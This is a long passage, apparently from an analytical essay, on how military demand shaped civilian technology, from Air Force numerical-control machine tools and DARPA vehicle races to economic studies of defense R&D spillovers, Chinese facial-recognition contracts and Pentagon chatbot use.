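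The control unit then moved the table from one point to the next. In a Bendix system, sensors returned an electrical pulse for every 0.0002 inch of movement. To cut a line that ran 1 inch along one axis and half an inch along the other, the unit had to count 5,000 pulses on the first axis in the time it counted 2,500 on the second, and correct either motor if that motor fell behind.

The operator clamped the metal in place, loaded the tape and started the machine. The first trial of a tape usually revealed errors, which someone had to correct, according to *Use Of Numerically Controlled Equipment Can Increase Productivity In Defense Plants* (1975), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office.

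General Electric had developed another way to automate the same machines, called *record-playback*. A machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat those movements and produce another part.

Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom of 1804, which followed holes that workers had punched into cards from a drawing on graph paper. He compares record-playback to player pianos that replayed a pianist's recorded performance. A recording could capture skill that the machinist couldn't put into words, so a shop that used record-playback still needed a good machinist. With numerical control, a programmer in an office had to work everything out in advance. But record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had already done. A person turning handwheels can't easily guide a tool along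 three axes at once, and the Air Force later wanted machines that could use five.

### The Air Force creates a market

In 1949 the Air Force gave Parsons a contract to build his machine. His main subcontractors, according to IEEE Computer Society's *John T. Parsons*, were IBM, the Snyder Corporation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a laboratory had built controls for guns during the war. The MIT engineers wanted the tool to cut continuously along a path instead of stopping at each point, which made the machine more capable but much more complicated. The Air Force backed them, and Parsons lost control of the project. MIT demonstrated its milling machine in September 1952.

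Most manufacturers were not interested. Noble reports that machine tool makers knew little about electronics, doubted they would earn their money back, and expected rapid changes to make any early design obsolete. By mid-1955 there were only a few projects in the aircraft industry, and the Air Force was paying for the most advanced of them.

The Air Force had also planned to stockpile large machine tools, because shortages had slowed mobilization for the Second World War and the Korean War. William Webster, an official at the command that bought the Air Force's equipment, saw that this program could introduce numerical control quickly. He and his colleagues rewrote the specifications to ask for numerical control instead of *tracer control*, in which a machine follows the outline of a physical template. The Air Force also decided to put the machines to work in its contractors' plants instead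 of storing them.

The Air Force ordered 63 new numerically controlled machines and paid to convert 42 machines it already owned, for a total of 105. Only three such systems existed at the time. The Air Force also paid the contractors to learn how to use and maintain the machines. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the control systems, estimated that the order brought public spending on numerical control to more than $62 million, including development. A short history by Brown gives $30 million for the machines alone, though it counts 120 of them.

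The companies that had held back now competed for the work. To qualify, a supplier had to cut a test part in front of Air Force representatives, and inspectors at Boeing checked the result. Four suppliers passed, and General Electric's controls went into 55 of the 105 machines.

### A common language

The four systems were incompatible, and by one estimate companies were using more than forty programming languages for them. The Air Force wanted to move production between plants in wartime, so it needed instructions that would work at any plant. The aircraft companies' trade association picked a standard tape and a standard arrangement of the controls. It also adopted APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a programming language that Douglas Ross and his group at MIT had designed by 1956.

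APT saved the programmer from listing every point. He described the surfaces of the part and wrote short instructions, such as telling the tool to turn left and follow one line until it passed another. A large computer worked out the coordinates, and a second program, the *postprocessor*, translated the result into the codes of a particular machine. One description could therefore serve any machine that had a postprocessor. Rosenberg put the cost of creating APT at about $33 million in public and private money, and the Air Force funded much of the work.

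APT could handle the most complex aircraft parts, but it needed the largest computers available, and its first programmers were professional mathematicians. Outside companies had to pay a large fee to join the group that developed it, and members treated the manuals as commercial secrets. Noble writes that government agencies then began to require the latest version of APT in their contracts, so a small firm might need it even to bid.

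In 1971 A. S. Thomas, whose company sold a simpler language called NUFORM, told a Senate committee that the requirement discriminated against firms that couldn't afford APT. Thomas had a commercial interest in the claim, but a 1974 study for the Army found that programming the same parts in NUFORM took only a third to a half as much time. He had offered to make the language public if the government would support its development. The Defense Department, which had already committed itself to APT, refused.

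### Why civilian factories waited

In 1958 *Dun's Review*, a business magazine, predicted that half of all machine tools built in 1963 would be numerically controlled. Noble reports that ten years after that date they still made up less than 1 percent of the machine tools in use in the United States. Machine tools last for decades, so the share in use lags well behind the share of new sales, and the numerically controlled ones did perhaps several percent of the work. Still, uptake was slow, and in 1971 only 5 percent of small businesses in the trade owned one. Of the roughly 5,000 machines that could cut along a continuous path, as MIT's did, well over 90 percent were in aircraft companies and related firms.

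Reynolds had pointed to the main obstacle in 1958, when he wrote that a company making parts for a competitive market could not yet justify the expense of the new machines. An Air Force contractor could, because the government usually paid its costs plus a profit. The machines were also idle about 80 percent of the time in 1959, partly because they broke down and partly because nobody could prepare tapes fast enough. The Small Business Administration offered small firms subsidized loans for up to 85 percent of the price, but it made only 66 loans in three years and ended the program in 1970.

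GAO found that even defense plants had saved less than planned with the machines, and that some had bought elaborate models they didn't need. A machine usually had to run for at least one full shift a day to beat conventional production. On suitable work, though, GAO wrote that a tenfold increase in productivity on some parts was not uncommon.

The Air Force was a lead user only if other industries eventually needed what it needed, and for the most part they didn't. Ralph Cross, who ran a machine tool company, estimated in 1957 that simple straight-line movements would meet 90 percent of industry's needs. Machines that moved a tool to a series of points, as Parsons had first imagined, were cheaper and easier to program. They outsold continuous-path machines by about ten to one during the 1960s, although no Air Force program supported them. Bendix, which had built its business on aircraft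 work, did not seriously try to sell the simpler type until the mid-1960s.

Numerical control became common after its price fell, and foreign manufacturers did much to lower it. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) traces the first machines for wide commercial use to Japan in the late 1960s. American machines used costly sensors to measure the position of the cutting edge. Japanese makers left the sensors out and assumed that the tool had gone where the motor sent it. At first this was not accurate enough for aircraft, but it was good enough for many other industries. In the mid-1970s microprocessors replaced special-purpose circuits, which made the machines cheaper and more flexible and made the sensors affordable for ordinary buyers. Engineers began to call the technology *computer numerical control*, or CNC.

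By 1981 Japanese companies held more than 60 percent of the world market for CNC lathes, and American companies held about 10 percent. Boustan and colleagues estimate that by 1990, 35 years after the Air Force's order, CNC machines made up as much as 40 percent of the value of machine tools in the industries that relied most on the types of tools suited to CNC, such as aircraft, and about 25 percent in motor vehicles.

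### Did military buying make the machines too expensive?

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, argued in *How the Yankees Lost Their Know-how*, the prologue to his 1983 book *Profits without Production*, that the Air Force had damaged the industry it was trying to modernize. American machine tool makers, he wrote, had long offset rising wages by finding cheaper ways to work, which kept their prices low and their customers replacing old machines with better ones. Then the most capable makers began to work for the Pentagon, which gave cost a weight of only 15 percent when it chose contractors and let them pass higher costs on. They lost the habit of holding costs down, and civilian customers stopped replacing their machines.

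Melman reports that American machine tool prices rose 85 percent between 1971 and 1978, while industrial workers' hourly earnings rose 72 percent. Machine tool prices in Japan rose 51 percent. By 1978, only 31 percent of the machine tools in American factories were under ten years old, compared with 61 percent in Japan.

The price figures are weaker evidence than they look. Relative to wages, an American machine tool became only about 8 percent more expensive in those seven years (1.85 ÷ 1.72 ≈ 1.08). That reverses the old pattern of machines getting steadily cheaper relative to labor, but on its own it is a small change to explain the decline of an industry. Melman also blames the industry's managers for investing abroad, looking for quick profits and building machines in small batches when the Japanese built them on a regular monthly schedule.

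Melman's British example also counts against making the Pentagon the main cause of decline. He studied British machine tool makers in 1959 and urged them to adopt steadier, larger-scale production. They refused, and by the mid-1970s the largest firms were failing, even though they were not Pentagon suppliers. Bendix's experience supports a narrower version of Melman's claim. Its executives admitted that their engineers and salespeople had concentrated on aircraft work and neglected the much larger market for simple machines.

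### What survives of Noble's case

Noble doubts that numerical control won because it was the better technology. He argues that the Air Force wanted to command production from a distance, engineers liked the elegance of a fully automatic system, and managers hoped to depend less on skilled workers, who were often union members. Together they had the money and authority to reject the alternatives. After that, each new investment in numerical control made record-playback look less realistic.

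He has plenty of evidence of what these people wanted. Earl Troup of General Electric said that control would shift to management, which would no longer depend on the operator. Stulen remembered MIT engineers saying they preferred to have law students run the machine because machinists would tinker with it. After the 1952 demonstration, Alan Smith, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, wrote to an MIT engineer that it signaled "emancipation from human workers." An Air Force film from the 1960s showed a manager speaking an order into a microphone on his desk and a factory carrying it out with no one in between.

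The journalist James Fallows reviewed Noble's book in 1984 for The New York Review of Books and later called it "a mixture of the masterful and the overstated." He admired its history of how the machines came into use but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of skill.

B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote to the magazine to object. Most firms in his trade were *job shops*, small businesses that make parts to order, and they found numerical control useful for batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen a shop adopt the machines successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge. That machinist now planned the cutting as well as supervising it, which Kuttner saw as a gain in skill. He agreed that aircraft companies had separated programming from cutting, but said they held fewer than 10 percent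 of the machines, while job shops held about 90 percent.

Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees held 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines, so Kuttner was wrong about who owned them. But the same plants held 60 percent of all machine tools, so by then numerically controlled machines were no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. Noble reports that in 1973 shops with fewer than 100 employees owned only 22 percent of the numerically controlled machines. So the smaller plants' share nearly doubled in ten years, and Kuttner's description was becoming true of more of the industry.

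Boustan and colleagues have since measured what happened to workers. They started from the mix of machine tools in each industry in 1958, before CNC had spread, and used export data from Japan, Germany and Italy to estimate how quickly each type of tool became computerized. Because they left out American production, demand from American factories is less likely to distort the result. Between 1970 and 2010, industries more exposed to CNC raised output per worker and cut production jobs, and demand shifted from workers without a college education to graduates. A version of the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal (Boustan and colleagues, 2025).

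These findings support Noble's view that managers used the machines to replace skilled labor, but they also show that the harm was limited. Jobs in other kinds of manufacturing and in trade made up for those men lost in metalworking, and total employment among women rose. Unions came closest to limiting automation, and they at least partly succeeded. Their members lost fewer jobs than other workers, either because unionized firms adopted CNC more slowly or because they reduced their workforce more gradually.

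The evidence on the skills of the workers who remained is mixed. Boustan and colleagues cite one study in which plants with CNC demanded more skill from new machine operators, and another in which shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders. None of this work tests Noble's claim about record-playback, the rejected alternative, because no large industry ever used it.

His claim that the Air Force created the early market stands. Manufacturers had seen the machine demonstrated for three years and done little, but they acted as soon as the Air Force placed its order. His claim that the Air Force's needs made the design expensive also stands. Committee minutes, contracts and engineers' testimony support it, and Boustan and colleagues agree with him. Managers clearly wanted more control over the shop floor, but this doesn't show that their wish decided the matter, because aircraft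 companies also needed parts that even skilled machinists could hardly make by hand.

That need is also the main reason to doubt that politics alone defeated record-playback. Giddings and Lewis, a machine tool maker, began with record-playback on a large milling machine it was building for Lockheed at the Air Force's expense. In 1953 it hired MIT's engineers to develop a computer that would prepare the magnetic tape from numbers instead. Other companies were still selling record-playback lathes around 1960. When Japanese companies set out to supply small civilian manufacturers, they simplified numerical control instead of returning to record-playback. Their choice was not wholly independent, since the Air Force had paid to develop numerical control for a decade.

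Cheap, simple numerical control is the more plausible lost alternative. Noble names several inventors who had proposed it around the time of Parsons's work, but American industry mostly neglected it while the Air Force was buying the expensive kind. He thinks this neglect substantially delayed civilian automation. If he is right, the Air Force pushed its own suppliers into automation early but held other manufacturers back. It probably also sped up the development of the basic techniques that Japanese companies later made affordable.

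### Driverless vehicles

For vehicles, the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, offered a prize instead. In 2000 Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. For a race in March 2004, DARPA promised $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cover about 140 miles of desert fastest with no driver and no remote control. No vehicle finished, and the best one went about 7 miles.

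In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford University won $2 million. In November 2007 DARPA held a third race on the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's team won.

DARPA specified the task but not the design, so the races produced no expensive military standard. They mainly gave civilian industry people and a sensor. David Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company, entered the early races and then developed a spinning laser scanner that most of the 2007 finishers used. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, for the driverless car project it began in 2009 and later turned into Waymo. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Kyle Vogt, who had worked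 on an MIT entry as a student, co-founded the driverless taxi company Cruise, which General Motors bought.

Civilian companies came to use driverless vehicles far more than the armed forces did. The armed forces came nowhere near their 2015 goal, while Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2025. Driverless cars would probably have arrived without the races, since cars built by a German team under Ernst Dickmanns had already driven long distances on motorways with little human help in the 1990s. But the races brought together the people Google hired and gave them a reason to build whole vehicles that worked.

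The races took place on closed courses, and Google had to ask state legislatures for permission to use public roads. Nevada passed the first state law allowing driverless cars in 2011, after Google had lobbied for it.

### Siri

In 2003 DARPA hired SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, to lead a project called CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). Several hundred researchers at more than twenty institutions worked on software meant to manage a person's e-mail, meetings and schedule and to improve by watching how that person worked. The project cost about $150 million over five years.

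In late 2007 SRI set up a separate company, Siri, to sell a personal assistant to the public. Adam Cheyer, a chief engineer on CALO, co-founded it. The company released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into a new iPhone in October 2011.

Siri came only partly from CALO. CALO's researchers had concentrated on software that learned from its user, while the first Siri mostly matched requests to online services, such as one that booked restaurant tables. Its speech recognition came from another company, Nuance, and SRI had also studied phone assistants for commercial clients. DARPA mainly contributed by paying a large team to work on assistants for years, as the Air Force had once paid IBM's engineers to learn how to build SAGE.

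The Army put some of the project's software into a system that officers used to share maps and plans, but the public became by far the larger user. Apple said in 2024 that Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day. Most were small errands, such as setting a timer or sending a message, so Siri took over few decisions from its users.

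## How large are military spillovers when economists measure them?

Economists can't measure spillovers just by checking whether industries that receive more defense money do more research of their own, because governments don't hand out that money at random. Missile designers bought chips in the 1960s, when the electronics industry was already growing fast. Electronics companies would have spent more on research in those years anyway, but in a simple correlation the whole increase would look like an effect of the missile programs. The bias can also run the other way. If a ministry gives contracts to a struggling aircraft maker to keep it alive, defense money will seem to cause decline.

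Economists therefore look for changes in military spending that are unrelated to the prospects of the companies that receive it. They use wars and sudden threats, as well as arbitrary cutoffs, such as the score that separates the last company to win a contract from the first to lose.

### Private research that follows public money

Public funding for research and development (R&D) can reduce private spending on research. A company may take a grant for work it would have paid for itself, or a large military program may hire so many engineers that other projects can't find enough. Economists call this *crowding out*. Companies may instead respond to public money by spending more of their own, which is called *crowding in*.

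Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is stronger. They used data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual companies in France. To avoid the problem of favored industries, they worked out how much defense research money an industry would get if it simply received its usual share of the national total:

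Z = s × D,

where D is a country's total spending on defense research in a given year and s is the industry's usual share. Suppose aerospace usually gets 30 percent. If an attack leads the government to raise the total from $40 billion to $60 billion, predicted funding for aerospace rises from $12 billion to $18 billion, however promising or unpromising aerospace happens to look. Z is an *instrumental variable*, and Moretti and colleagues relied only on the changes in public funding that it predicts.

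"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" finds that a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D led companies to increase their own R&D by 5 to 6 percent on average, an effect economists call crowding in. A 2019 version of the paper put the figure at 4.3 percent. Productivity also rose in the industries where defense money had drawn in private research.

What this means in dollars depends on who was paying for the industry's research to begin with. Suppose the government pays for $1 billion of it and companies pay for $4 billion. A 10 percent increase costs taxpayers $100 million, and companies add 5 to 6 percent of $4 billion, or $200 million to $240 million. Each extra public dollar brings at least two private ones. Now suppose companies were paying for only $500 million, as they might in an industry that works mainly for the military. They would add $25 million to $30 million, or about a quarter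 for each public dollar. In general, an extra public dollar brings in

e × P/G

private dollars, where P is private funding, G is public funding and e is 0.5 to 0.6.

ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, applied the earlier 4.3 percent figure to the whole United States and concluded that $70 billion of defense R&D in 2004 had brought in about $71 billion of private R&D. This is a rough guide at best, because it uses an estimate of the effect of modest changes in funding to guess what would happen if all of the funding vanished.

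Private research also includes some military research. American defense contractors spend their own money on research to win weapons contracts, and statisticians count that spending as private. Military buildups usually bring more weapons orders as well as more research money, and companies may be responding to the orders. So the 5 to 6 percent is good evidence against crowding out, but it doesn't show how much of the new research was useful outside the defense industry.

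Moretti and colleagues also found that when one country's government spent more on an industry's R&D, companies in the same industry abroad spent more on R&D too. A military could therefore influence civilian industry in countries whose own armed forces buy very little.

### Orders for products

Most military money pays for products rather than research. *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?* (Mirko Draca, 2013) studies these purchases using Pentagon contracts with publicly traded American companies from 1966 to 2003. It relies mainly on the buildup of the early 1980s, when the Pentagon sharply increased its spending on some types of products but not others. Companies that already made the favored products got more orders for reasons unrelated to their own merit.

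Draca found that a 10 percent increase in a company's military sales raised both its patenting and its R&D by about 0.7 percent. That is far less than the 5 to 6 percent Moretti and colleagues found, but the results don't conflict, because money spent on tanks mostly pays for steel and labor rather than research. At the height of the buildup, military purchases accounted for about 11 percent of the rise in patenting relative to company size and about 6.5 percent of the rise in R&D, while the defense sector's share of output was about 4 percent.

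A promise to buy may matter as much as the purchase. Early research is risky for a company, which may have no customer for the result even if the research succeeds. Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca argue in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (2021) that the US government solves this problem when companies can expect it to buy the results. Their evidence covers all federal contracts, of which the Pentagon's are the largest part.

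The way a military words its request also changes the result. The US Air Force's program for small businesses has run two kinds of competition at the same time. In a conventional competition, the Air Force describes the product it wants. In an open one, it invites companies to propose any of their technologies that it might use. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. They report that winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract private investors and more likely to sell its technology to the military later. Winning a conventional competition had neither effect and mainly made the company more likely to win further awards of the same kind.

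This fits the history of machine tools, where the Air Force specified elaborate machines that most civilian factories didn't need. A military probably influences civilian products more when it lets suppliers adapt something they could also sell elsewhere. But in that case the supplier has largely chosen the direction of development, and the military has sped that development up.

### Productivity across the whole economy

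Studies of companies and industries can miss benefits that reach everyone else. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) looks for these benefits in the productivity of the entire American business sector.

They collected every change in Congress's research funding for five large agencies between 1947 and 2019 and examined the 257 that were big enough to count. For each one, they read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress made it. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the 2009 stimulus. Congress made the rest for other reasons, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or curing cancer. They dated each change from when the funding took effect rather than when agencies spent it, because companies can anticipate the spending and may act early.

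Then they estimated, for each quarter up to 15 years ahead, how productivity differed after an unexpected change in funding. In simplified form the equation is

y(t+h) = c + γ(h)·z(t) + controls + error,

where y is productivity, z is the unexpected change and γ(h) is its effect h quarters later. Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. The controls include earlier productivity, earlier research and stock prices in high-tech industries, which tend to rise when investors expect new inventions.

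An increase in nondefense research large enough to raise the government's stock of R&D by 1 percent raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent after 15 years, with no clear effect for the first several years. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on nondefense research at 140 to 210 percent, compared with 150 to 300 percent in an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D*.

They found little evidence that defense research produced any lasting gain in productivity within 15 years. Private R&D rose more after an increase in defense research than after an increase in nondefense research, but the rise later reversed. So the increase in private R&D that Moretti and colleagues measured may be real but do little for the wider economy.

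Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest several reasons. Much military research is secret. Most of the extra defense money goes to developing and improving particular products, whereas more of the nondefense money goes to basic research, which has more uses. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. The last explanation is plausible, since ARPA's computer network began operating in 1969 and businesses did not use the internet widely until the 1990s.

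Their defense estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. They count NASA as nondefense, and it received the largest part of the extra nondefense money, so some technology that grew out of the rivalry with the Soviet Union is on the civilian side of their comparison.

### What secrecy costs

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Gross (2022) used these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study what happens when the military stops knowledge from spreading.

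An examiner who thought an application bore on national defense passed it to a special committee, and the patent office issued a secrecy order if any of four agencies asked for one. The inventor could not publish or get a patent, and could be imprisoned for up to two years for disclosing the invention. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications, and lifted almost all of them at once in November 1945. The orders ended because the war did, so Gross could track what happened next to the affected companies and technologies.

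Companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Companies without war research contracts reacted most strongly. They could no longer sell their inventions commercially and often had no government customer for them. Large firms suffered less. At Du Pont, the one company Gross examined in detail, secrecy seems to have kept inventions off the market until the orders ended.

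Secrecy also hurt other inventors. Later patents were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time, and Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions never appeared. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of his study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed hidden only briefly, received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940.

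The secrecy policy worked as the government intended. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war was over. But the policy kept those terms from American industry as well as from Germany.

Such orders later became rare. The Patent Office issued 1,171 of them between 2005 and 2015, among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. A military can still classify work it pays for without using the Patent Office. Secrecy is less of an obstacle if a company can reuse what it learned without revealing it, and software often allows that because customers can use a program without seeing the data that trained it.

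### Chinese facial recognition

The most direct evidence on AI comes from China, where facial-recognition companies sell software to both the state and private customers. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether contracts with state security agencies led these companies to produce more commercial software. Most of the agencies were police departments, though a few handled border control and national security.

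The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. Chinese companies must register new software with a ministry, so the economists could also count each company's products. A machine-learning program used the products' descriptions to sort them into commercial software, such as a visual recognition system for shops, and government software, such as a system for monitoring traffic. In tests it assigned the right type of customer 72 percent of the time. It put ambiguous products in a third category, which was meant to keep the count of commercial products conservative.

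Companies that won state contracts were older and had more capital than companies that didn't, and might have grown faster anyway. So Beraja and colleagues mainly compared winners with other winners. All of the companies in the comparison had received a first contract from a security agency, but some agencies had far more video to share. The economists called a contract *data-rich* if the number of recent surveillance cameras per person in the local area was above the median when the agency signed it, and *data-scarce* if the number was below. They then measured how each company changed after its contract and compared the changes across the two groups, a method called *triple differences*.

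Three years after a data-scarce contract, companies had registered about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, adjusting for trends common to the sample. After a data-rich contract, the increase was about 7.7 products. The difference of about 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the additional government data, and equals roughly 20 percent of the commercial software these companies had produced before the contract.

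The 5.8 includes growth that may have helped the company win its contract, so it is not a good estimate of what an ordinary contract does. The 1.9 is more plausibly causal, because the two groups had been producing software at similar rates before their contracts. But it is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9. The gap also fluctuated, from about 1.0 after one year to 0.5 after eighteen months and 0.8 after two years, before it widened.

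The companies' output of government software also rose by about 2.9 more products after a data-rich contract than after a data-scarce one, so they did not produce commercial software by making less government software.

This effect is large for a single company but small for the industry. The additional data would have led the 387 companies whose first security contract was data-rich to register about 720 extra commercial products (387 × 1.86). Companies with no government contracts registered about 38,000 over the whole period. The comparison understates the effect if the 720 products sold better than average, which is possible because the companies that won contracts were larger. Beraja and colleagues could not observe sales or profits.

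### How could police video lead to products for shops?

In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang Province signed a contract for a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. A company building such a system would work with far more faces than it could easily collect itself, and could use the images, or an algorithm trained on them, to build a product that recognizes shoppers.

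Beraja and colleagues express this with a simple model. A company's output of commercial software is

q = F(d, p, s, n),

where d is government data, p is private data, s is everything else the company can use for both kinds of customer, such as tools for handling large datasets, and n is the staff and equipment it assigns to commercial work. More government data raises q directly, because the company doesn't use data up by training an algorithm with it. Government data also affects the other three inputs. The company learns to manage large datasets, which raises s. But it may move engineers to the police contract, which lowers n, and it may stop collecting data of its own, which lowers p. The total effect could therefore be negative. It was positive, which suggests that reusing data, algorithms and know-how outweighed the cost of serving the state.

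To separate reuse of the data from general learning, the economists looked at programs for storing and transmitting data. Companies produced more of these after a data-rich contract, so they seem to have learned something. The economists then adjusted for how much of this software each company had made before its contract, as a sign of how much it could gain from learning. The estimated effect on commercial products barely changed, so they concluded that the data and algorithms themselves mattered a good deal. They inferred this from the effect that remained after the adjustment, because nobody observed a company taking police video, or an algorithm trained on it, and using it in a shop.

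They also tested other explanations. Data-rich contracts might have been worth more money, or come from richer cities with more commercial customers. A police contract might have impressed private buyers as a mark of quality, or come with political connections. The result held when they accounted for contract size, local income and the tasks the contract specified. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, looked only at contracts outside a company's home province, or looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract and so had less to prove. These checks make the data explanation the most likely one, though they measured data by the number of cameras nearby, not by the video a company actually received.

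Bombardini (2021), in her conference comments, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, wrote that the study and a companion paper were the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial AI. The companion paper, by Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Andrew Kao, was published as *AI-tocracy* in 2023. It takes a different approach to the problem of who wins contracts, by studying purchases after protests. Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after protests, and a protest doesn't make the companies that sell it any better. Companies that won contracts after unrest went on to produce more software for both the state and private customers, and were more likely to export. The economists detected no harm to companies without contracts. The purchases also reduced later protests.

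It is less clear that armed forces would have the same effect. Faces look much the same to street cameras and shop cameras, so police video is almost ideal training data for a commercial product. Radar signals and drone footage of tanks are less suitable, and a military is more likely than the police to forbid their reuse. Military data on logistics, maintenance or medical care would be closer to what civilian companies need. Beraja and colleagues also name satellite images and health records as data that governments hold in large amounts and companies could use.

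### Nobody measured decisions or rules

These economists all measured how much companies spend, invent, produce or sell, but not how much they delegate decisions to machines. When a Chinese company registers a recognition system for shops, the registration adds one to the total whether the system counts customers or picks out people for a guard to stop. Higher productivity is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from a machine that replaces a person's judgment or from one that gives the person better information.

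The research on computerized machine tools by Boustan and colleagues comes closer, since they measured how many production workers lost their jobs. But they estimated the effect of the machines regardless of who paid to develop them, so their results don't isolate the military's part.

Economists have tested two of the five claims in the argument about an exempt military: that military demand changes suppliers, and that those changes reach civilian products. The evidence for both is reasonably good, at least for some industries and kinds of contract. But nobody in this literature has checked whether a bank or hospital near a military supplier handed more decisions to machines, or whether any legislature loosened a limit on delegation as a result.

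## Is the military ahead of or behind civilian industry in using AI?

Ruttan traced many civilian technologies to the Pentagon, but in 2005 he predicted that it would probably not be an important source of new *general-purpose technologies* again. These are technologies that many industries can use and improve, such as electric power and the computer. If his forecast holds for AI, the military mostly follows civilian industry and has little power to pull it into automation.

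Ruttan's reasons were mostly about the Pentagon's funding and incentives. By the turn of the century, defense purchases had fallen to less than half of their 1985 peak. Many strategists thought that the great powers would not fight each other again, so the Pentagon had turned to short-term needs and had less reason to fund work that might take decades to produce results. In 1993 it also stopped trying to keep several contractors competing to make each kind of weapon. Mergers followed, and Ruttan notes that the number of contractors with more than $1 billion in sales fell from fifteen to four in three years.

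He did not expect private companies to take the Pentagon's place, because few of them could wait twenty or thirty years for a return and some of the largest had almost given up basic research. He guessed that the next half century would bring small improvements to existing technologies and slower productivity growth.

Private companies built the leading AI models, which supports Ruttan's view of the military but seems to contradict his view of business. Yet AI does fit his rule that such technologies need decades of public money before companies can profit from them. The Pentagon's research agency had funded AI research since the early 1960s. Ruttan admitted that in the mid-1970s he would have seen little commercial promise in that work, which shows how easy it is to misjudge which military programs will matter later.

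One of his premises no longer holds. The Defense Department committed $58.8 billion to research and development in fiscal year 2019 and $97.9 billion in 2024, an increase of about 38 percent after inflation, according to *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, a 2026 release from NCSES, the US government's center for research statistics. The Congressional Budget Office attributes the growth of research within the weapons budget to a shift from fighting insurgents to preparing for war against advanced militaries.

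### The Pentagon's share of research

In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American R&D. Defense received 81 percent of the federal money, so it accounted for about 53 percent of the national total. By 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021), the federal share had fallen to 21 percent and defense's share of the federal money to 49 percent, so defense accounted for about 10 percent of the national total. Over the same period, American defense R&D fell from 36 percent of global R&D to 3.1 percent.

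The military reached this position without cutting its research. Adjusted for inflation, federal R&D as a whole more than doubled between 1960 and 2019, but business R&D grew more than fifteenfold, and other countries' spending also grew quickly.

The recent increases have not restored the Pentagon's share. American R&D totaled an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, so the Defense Department's $97.9 billion was again about 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because the department's figure counts money committed during a fiscal year and the national figure counts money spent. Since 2016 the department's figure has also left out upgrades to weapons already in service. Its broader budget for research, development, testing and evaluation was $144.4 billion, which would be about 15 percent.

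Some published comparisons are less reliable. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) puts the Pentagon's share of American R&D at 40 percent in 1987 and 6.6 percent in 2022. In 1987, all federal agencies committed $55.3 billion to R&D, about 44 percent of the national total. A 40 percent share for the Pentagon would have left only about 4 percent for all other federal R&D, including medicine, space and energy.

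*Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026), by the staff of the national security website War on the Rocks, concludes that the Pentagon must now court commercial innovation instead of driving it, though it is still the dominant federal funder of engineering research. But who pays for research is a poor guide to who uses the results, since a military that invented none of its AI could still be the first to trust it with a particular job.

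### Office work

The Pentagon's main AI service for its staff is GenAI.mil, a website that gives them access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude would also have joined if not for a dispute over contract terms. The models may handle sensitive but not classified information. The Pentagon expects people to use its version of ChatGPT mainly for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms.

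The Pentagon hopes to reach more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors with GenAI.mil. In early 2026 officials claimed more than a million "unique users," meaning people who had logged in at least once. That total includes both people who tried the service for five minutes in December and people who work with it every day. Neither number measures how much work people have handed over to it.

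The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they have used AI in any business function during the past two weeks, and about one in five said yes in 2026. That definition is stricter about time but counts companies instead of people. A family restaurant with four employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000, and the whole Defense Department would count as one user. These figures don't show whether a typical officer uses AI more than a typical manager.

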